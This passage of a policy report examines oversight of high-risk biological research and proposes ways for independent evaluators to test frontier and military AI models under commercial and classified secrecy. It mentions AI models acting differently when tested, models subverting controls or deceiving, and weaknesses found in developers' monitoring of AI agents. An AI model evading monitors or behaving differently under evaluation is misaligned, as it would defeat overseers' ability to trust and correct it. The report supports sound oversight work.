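The CDC also declined at first to tell the public why it had ordered the shutdown, citing national security. ABC7, a local television station, later obtained CDC documents that listed the violations, some of which the agency had labelled serious. Disclosing a missed training course would reveal little of military value, though disclosing the details of a laboratory's security might. Federal law lets the agencies withhold an inspection report that identifies a laboratory if they decide that releasing it would endanger the public, so people living near Fort Detrick could not read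 the findings of the regulator that protected them.

### Rules on risky research

Under the Select Agent Program, federal regulators check whether a laboratory can handle a germ safely. Separate policies cover whether scientists should do a particular experiment at all, such as one that makes a virus spread more easily. These policies mostly work through conditions on federal money and have changed a great deal since 2024.

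The first broad US oversight policy, *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), covered 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment. It required agencies to search their "unclassified" projects for research that someone could misuse. If an agency could not reduce a project's risks enough, it could stop the funding, ask the scientists to leave details out of their publications, or classify the research and perhaps refer it to another agency. Classification was therefore a safety measure that also removed a project from the policy's scope. It might keep a recipe away from terrorists, but it would not make an accident less likely. The Select Agent Program would still regulate containment.

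The next major version, *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), applied to research that agencies conducted or funded, and its statement of scope did not exclude classified projects. For the riskiest experiments, officials outside the funding office had to agree that the benefits justified the risks. Agencies were to publish a joint annual summary, leaving out anything that could harm national security.

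The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes a germ more harmful) until officials wrote a replacement policy, and gave them 120 days to do so. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that the order left it unclear which rules applied. The new policy did not appear until July 28, 2026 (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

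The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A single new review body must examine any project that might fall into that category before an agency can fund it. The policy has no stated exemption for classified work, and its definition of a researcher includes people at government laboratories. If a project is critical to national security, an agency head can request a review within 30 days instead of about 90, but the policy as written does not allow the agency to skip the review.

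Several things could weaken the policy for secret projects. Its main penalty is the loss of federal money for up to five years, which would matter much more to a university than to a defence agency that does its own research. The agencies that fund the research also set up the review body, which is meant to be independent, and the policy doesn't specify whether the body's members must have clearances. A president could change the policy or make a secret exception to it, because it is not a statute. The review body must report publicly every year but may omit information that might compromise national security.

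Scientists have a different objection. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes experts who fear that limiting carefully regulated research will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The limits could also weaken biodefence, since the Jefferson plan to make a modified anthrax strain might now be hard to fund. The policy does allow work on vaccines and other protection against biological weapons, so its effect depends largely on which research the review body counts as protective.

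In April 2025 the Center for Health Security (2025), a research group at Johns Hopkins University, proposed that the National Security Council or the White House science office review and approve all classified life science research every quarter. The 2026 policy instead gives White House officials annual reports on the projects that the new body has reviewed. The quarterly reviews would have been better at catching a project that an agency had wrongly decided not to submit.

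Guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) also require local review. An institution that receives NIH money for genetic engineering research needs a biosafety committee of at least five people, including two from outside the institution who represent the community. Since June 2025 these institutions have had to publish their committees' minutes. A local doctor on the committee could ask what would happen if a virus escaped, but could not see the plans for a classified experiment without a clearance and a need to know. The institution could have members with clearances review the experiment instead, but they would be more likely to work in defence and could not tell their neighbours what they learned.

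The 2026 policy also encourages institutions to include local people on the committees that look for dangerous gain-of-function research, under nondisclosure agreements where necessary, but these agreements cannot replace a security clearance.

### Could civilians inspect military AI in the same way?

The laboratory cases weaken the argument that defence work is too sensitive for civil safety inspectors. The CDC has stopped work at two Army laboratories, one of them central to American biodefence. It could do this because Congress had passed a law that covered federal agencies and allowed inspectors to enter laboratories and suspend work. No American regulator has comparable powers over AI, and CAISI cannot even require a company to hand over a model for testing.

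A similar law for AI would need to avoid the mistakes made at Dugway. Inspectors there checked procedures and rooms, but the danger was in the product. An AI inspector would do better to test, without warning, the version of a model that officers use.

An outside recipient of Dugway's anthrax discovered the Army's mistake by checking what it had received. An AI model that runs only on a secret network has no outside customers who might notice a fault, so official inspectors would need to be more thorough than the CDC was.

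Suspending an AI model would also be more difficult than suspending laboratory work. A laboratory can lock its freezers, and the main harm is delayed research. Suspending a model that soldiers were using to plan an evacuation could be more dangerous than the fault itself. A law could let the inspector block new uses at once, while giving commanders a short period to replace a model already in operation.

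Deciding what to inspect is also harder in AI than in biology. The Select Agent Program works from a list of germs, and scientists can usually agree on whether a sample contains anthrax. AI has no such list, and a model can gain new abilities when someone connects it to better tools.

The biological rules don't fill this gap. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including software that designs new germs, unless a foreign country or organisation of concern is involved. It applies once someone proposes to make the germ. A defence agency could therefore train a model to design dangerous viruses without submitting the project to the new review body, as long as nobody planned to make the viruses.

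## How outside evaluators can work under secrecy

If a defence agency trained a model to design dangerous viruses, outsiders would learn what it could do only if an independent evaluator tested it and had permission to report the results. Evaluators face a similar problem with commercial secrets. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside their offices, and the results give a fair idea of what outsiders could achieve on a classified network.

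### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses the questions, who grants access, who pays, who can redact the report and who decides whether to publish it. An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still depend on the developer for access, or have full access but no right to publish.

METR, the nonprofit that helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, worked with Anthropic under three different sets of terms that autumn. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to test the model. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal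 report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions. In November, METR published a much deeper study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether it mattered.

A veto over publication can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose an agency commissions 20 evaluations, eight find a serious problem, and the agency blocks six of those eight. The public sees serious problems in two of the 14 published reports, or 14%, when the true rate is 40%. The agency could limit this effect by announcing each evaluation when it begins, so that people could ask about any whose reports never appear.

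Financial dependence is probably the easiest kind to remove. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, though it used the company's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to turn down a developer's fee, but a smaller evaluator may not be able to. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, which would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. They also recommend a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms.

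Access is harder to secure because a developer that admits evaluators voluntarily can stop admitting them. A law can make outside evaluation mandatory. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites SB 315 in Illinois, which requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow the law's safety rules, though the developer still chooses the auditor.

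### What each level of access allows

| Access to | What an evaluator can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the model and its filters respond to particular requests | Whether other versions behave the same way |
| An unreleased model, over a network connection | What the model can do before release, sometimes with its safeguards off | How the developer uses and controls the model internally |
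| The weights | Whether the model's internal calculations suggest something that its answers hide | How to interpret many of those calculations |
| Records and staff | How the model changed during training, and whether the developer followed its own rules | Whether the records are complete |
| Live internal systems | Whether monitoring and security controls work in practice | Anything outside the agreed scope |

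Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a nearly finished model over a network connection. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that such testing could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in the model's development. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. The danger also depends on the developer's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. A model may also behave better if it recognises that someone is testing it. An evaluator who can read the model's written reasoning has some chance of noticing this, and METR could read Mythos 5.1's reasoning.

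On a classified network, evaluators would also need to see the data and software connected to the model.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer with access close to that of its own staff. Charnock and colleagues date the first one to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In another that summer, the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI but could not question the model involved or get direct access to some of the infrastructure data. There were also so many records that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

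The next arrangement was meant to last longer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The six team members use company computers and have a workspace in the company. Anthropic cannot veto their risk assessments but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks, although the law requires banks to admit examiners and METR is there only by agreement.

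In November OpenAI signed agreements with the four assessors listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the limits it worked under, so readers should at least be able to tell whether it found no problem or could not investigate the question.

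OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the actual programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and the planned studies but agrees that they fall short of the promise. A narrow scope is reasonable for some of this work, since Transluce does not need to see OpenAI's finances to judge whether a test for deception is any good. But evaluators who must stay within an agreed scope are less likely to find problems that nobody anticipated.

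### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its November study, METR looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because when a model helps build its successor, people have less time to check either one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study between August 12 and October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

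Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but were very unsure.

Part of the evidence was a score that combines results from many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

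Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) especially regrets the loss of METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

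Readers can check some of the benchmark argument. METR's chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models, so a statistician could fit a different curve to the same points. But nobody outside the company can run those models to confirm the scores. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and never asked to try the models. The 80% estimate is even harder to check because it depends on METR's judgment of evidence that readers cannot see. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

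Access to private data let METR find something that readers of Anthropic's publications could not. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator with security clearance could make the same comparison between a defence agency's public summary and its classified report.

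Anthropic defended the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. This is partly a safety argument, since faster rivals would leave everyone less time to prepare, but it could justify removing almost any technical detail. Ajeya Cotra of METR had made the opposite case in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because outside scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring lenient ones. Companies also learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a description of how a monitoring system failed would help a rival's safety team much more than it would help the rival train a better model.

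### Audit levels and embedded staff on a classified network

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI generally. At level 2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

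The Pentagon could publish the assurance level of a classified audit without publishing the findings. People would then know whether the auditors had examined the system in depth or only read a briefing. But a developer could not assume that the level given to its public chatbot also applied to a copy retrained for the military. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and want its conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. If officers connected the model to new targeting software, an earlier audit might no longer apply, and on a secret network the public would depend on the Pentagon to say so.

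Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous embedded assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions. They would take serious problems to the developer's board and, if that failed, to the government.

At Cedar Flat, the invented data centre, evaluators working inside the developer could watch it retrain a model to refuse fewer military requests and could examine the developer's tests before delivery. After delivery, they would see no more than the developer could, which in the case of Claude Gov was very little. To follow the model in use, they would have to work inside the Pentagon or at the contractor that ran the system. Reporting problems to the government would mean reporting them to the customer, so the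 evaluators would need a route to the inspector general or to Congress.

### Cleared evaluators and paired reports

If the Pentagon wanted outsiders to test the model in its own hall at Cedar Flat, it would first have to sponsor their security clearances. The evaluators would leave their phones and laptops outside a secure room, then run the tests and write their report inside it. They might lack their usual tools. The Hugging Face investigators used AI agents to go through the records, but on a closed network the only AI available might be the model being tested.

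Evaluators without clearances could do much of the work before the model reached that room. If its contract allowed it, the developer could let them test the retrained copy in an ordinary hall, using harmless data. The cleared team would then only need to check how the model behaved with secret data and military software. This would not work if the developer had trained the copy on classified documents, because the weights might reveal some of their contents.

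The evaluators could then write two reports, a full one for people with clearances and a shorter one for the public. METR (2026) did something similar with commercial secrets in March, when it compared the full text of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 with the public version and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for them. A cleared evaluator could tell the public whether the secret part of a report contradicted the published part without revealing the secret part. The nuclear safety board already publishes its recommendations without the classified parts.

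Someone with the power to act on the full report also has to read it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give Congress the evidence that the company removed from METR's study. For a military model, the armed services and intelligence committees could receive the classified report directly. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that, for the NSA's tests of frontier models, the government keep its benchmarks secret but publish a simple measure of computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

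### Who should test the models?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June 2026 order for letting the NSA's director both set the threshold for a covered model and decide which models cross it. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint some of its federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres are private nonprofit or university organisations that work under long-term government contracts. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE, Carnegie Mellon University and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and restrictions on outside work keep them from relying on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve a commercial cloud service that an outside assessor has tested.

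This would give the NSA a competent second opinion fairly quickly, but the research centres are more independent of the developers than of the government. The Institute for Defense Analyses centre on the Federation's list does much of its work for the NSA, which sponsors it. Its scientists might well tell the NSA that a benchmark was flawed, but they probably wouldn't tell the public. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the Federation proposes a new research centre for the Commerce Department. That centre would depend less on the NSA but would need time to recruit staff and get them clearances.

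The Federation also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that receive covered models early. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does. Organisations could then see whether they qualified, while the list of partners stayed secret.

In an earlier Apollo Research memo, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) point out that developers will probably never release military models to the public. These models therefore miss the outside testing that some models receive before release, and independent researchers cannot examine them afterwards. Pistillo and Stix propose that the agencies themselves test the models, first under controlled conditions and then in realistic use, starting with unclassified information and low-stakes tasks.

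Under this proposal, an agency would decide before testing how often a model would be allowed to fail, how many tests to run and how much access the testers needed. It could write these requirements into a prototype contract and refuse to award the larger production contract if the model didn't meet them. Setting the requirements first would make it harder for officials to excuse a bad result. But the results would go to the agency that wanted to buy the model, and Pistillo and Stix do not propose a public report. An outside evaluator with a security clearance could add to their proposal by confirming that the agency had set the requirements in advance and kept to them.

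### Problems with cleared evaluators

A government that grants clearances can also withdraw them. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges have generally been reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted his claims about fraud in the 2020 election. He also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs worked. An evaluation firm that published an unwelcome finding could likewise lose all its classified work, including projects run by staff who had nothing to do with the finding. Congress could reduce this risk by letting evaluators keep their access until an independent panel reviews the decision to revoke it, unless there is evidence of a leak.

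People with access to the most sensitive secrets usually have to submit their writing to the government before publication, even after they leave their jobs. This review can be slow, and officials can misuse it. In April 2020 a career official finished checking a book by John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, and concluded that it no longer contained classified information. The White House then had a political appointee review the book again, and he concluded that it still did. A delay of a few months could make a report on an AI model useless. The evaluators' contract could set a review deadline of, say, 30 days, after which they could publish everything except passages that the agency had given written reasons for withholding.

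Prepublication review could also interfere with work on public models. Someone who had seen the NSA's test results for a chatbot would have to be careful about discussing the same chatbot in public, even if they relied only on their own tests. An organisation like METR might therefore need separate teams for classified and public work, which would be difficult for a group that can spare only two or three people for a major study.

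Clearances are generally available only to American citizens, and many AI researchers are not American. Apollo Research, for example, began in London. Background checks often take months. But the number of people needed is not enormous. METR's November study took about 2.5 people 11 weeks. Suppose that evaluators did one study of this size every quarter for each of the eight companies that agreed in May to put their AI on classified networks, and that each evaluator worked 45 weeks a year:

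2.5 × 11 × 4 × 8 ÷ 45 ≈ 20 people

The Pentagon could probably find 20 suitable people if it started early. It would be harder to persuade them to give up AI company salaries and the freedom to publish.

Even with clearances, evaluators would depend on the agency for accounts, records and a room to work in. An agency that disliked their questions could delay providing these without formally refusing. The nuclear safety board has had similar trouble despite a legal right to information, and evaluators with only a contract would be in a weaker position. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer give reasons whenever it refuses a request. In a classified programme, evaluators could send a list of refusals to the congressional committees.

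### The risk of leaks

Security officials can object that anyone who learns a secret might leak it, deliberately or by accident. A small evaluation group may also be an easier target for hackers than the NSA. METR (2026) reported two incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a digital key and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit for running public AI models. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

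This is a stronger argument against sending secrets to evaluators than against having evaluators work on site. If METR's staff use Anthropic's computers in Anthropic's offices, a hacker who breaks into METR's systems may find very little. However, embedded evaluators may overhear or come across information unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated projects, limiting what they can take out of the building and making them wait before they join a competitor.

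The added risk also depends on how many people already know the secret. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. At a company where 2,000 people have access, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.9999^2000 ≈ 18.1%

Six evaluators would raise the risk of a leak to about 18.2%. In a secret programme with only 20 members, they would raise it from 0.20% to 0.26%. The second increase is much larger relative to the original risk, but both are less than a tenth of a percentage point. A leak from the small programme might do far more damage, so an agency could reasonably admit two evaluators instead of six, but based on these figures it has little reason to admit none.

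Evaluators can also prevent leaks. Within three weeks, the METR employee who tested Anthropic's monitoring in March found weaknesses that a spy or a misbehaving AI agent might have used. In October, two people from METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, also within three weeks. The developers' own staff had missed these weaknesses, but nobody has measured whether evaluators prevent more harm than they cause.

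A report on an unrepaired weakness can help an attacker. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors therefore include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The same rule would make sense for a military network, where repairs may take longer, but it would need a time limit. Without a time limit, an agency could keep a finding secret indefinitely by never finishing the repair.
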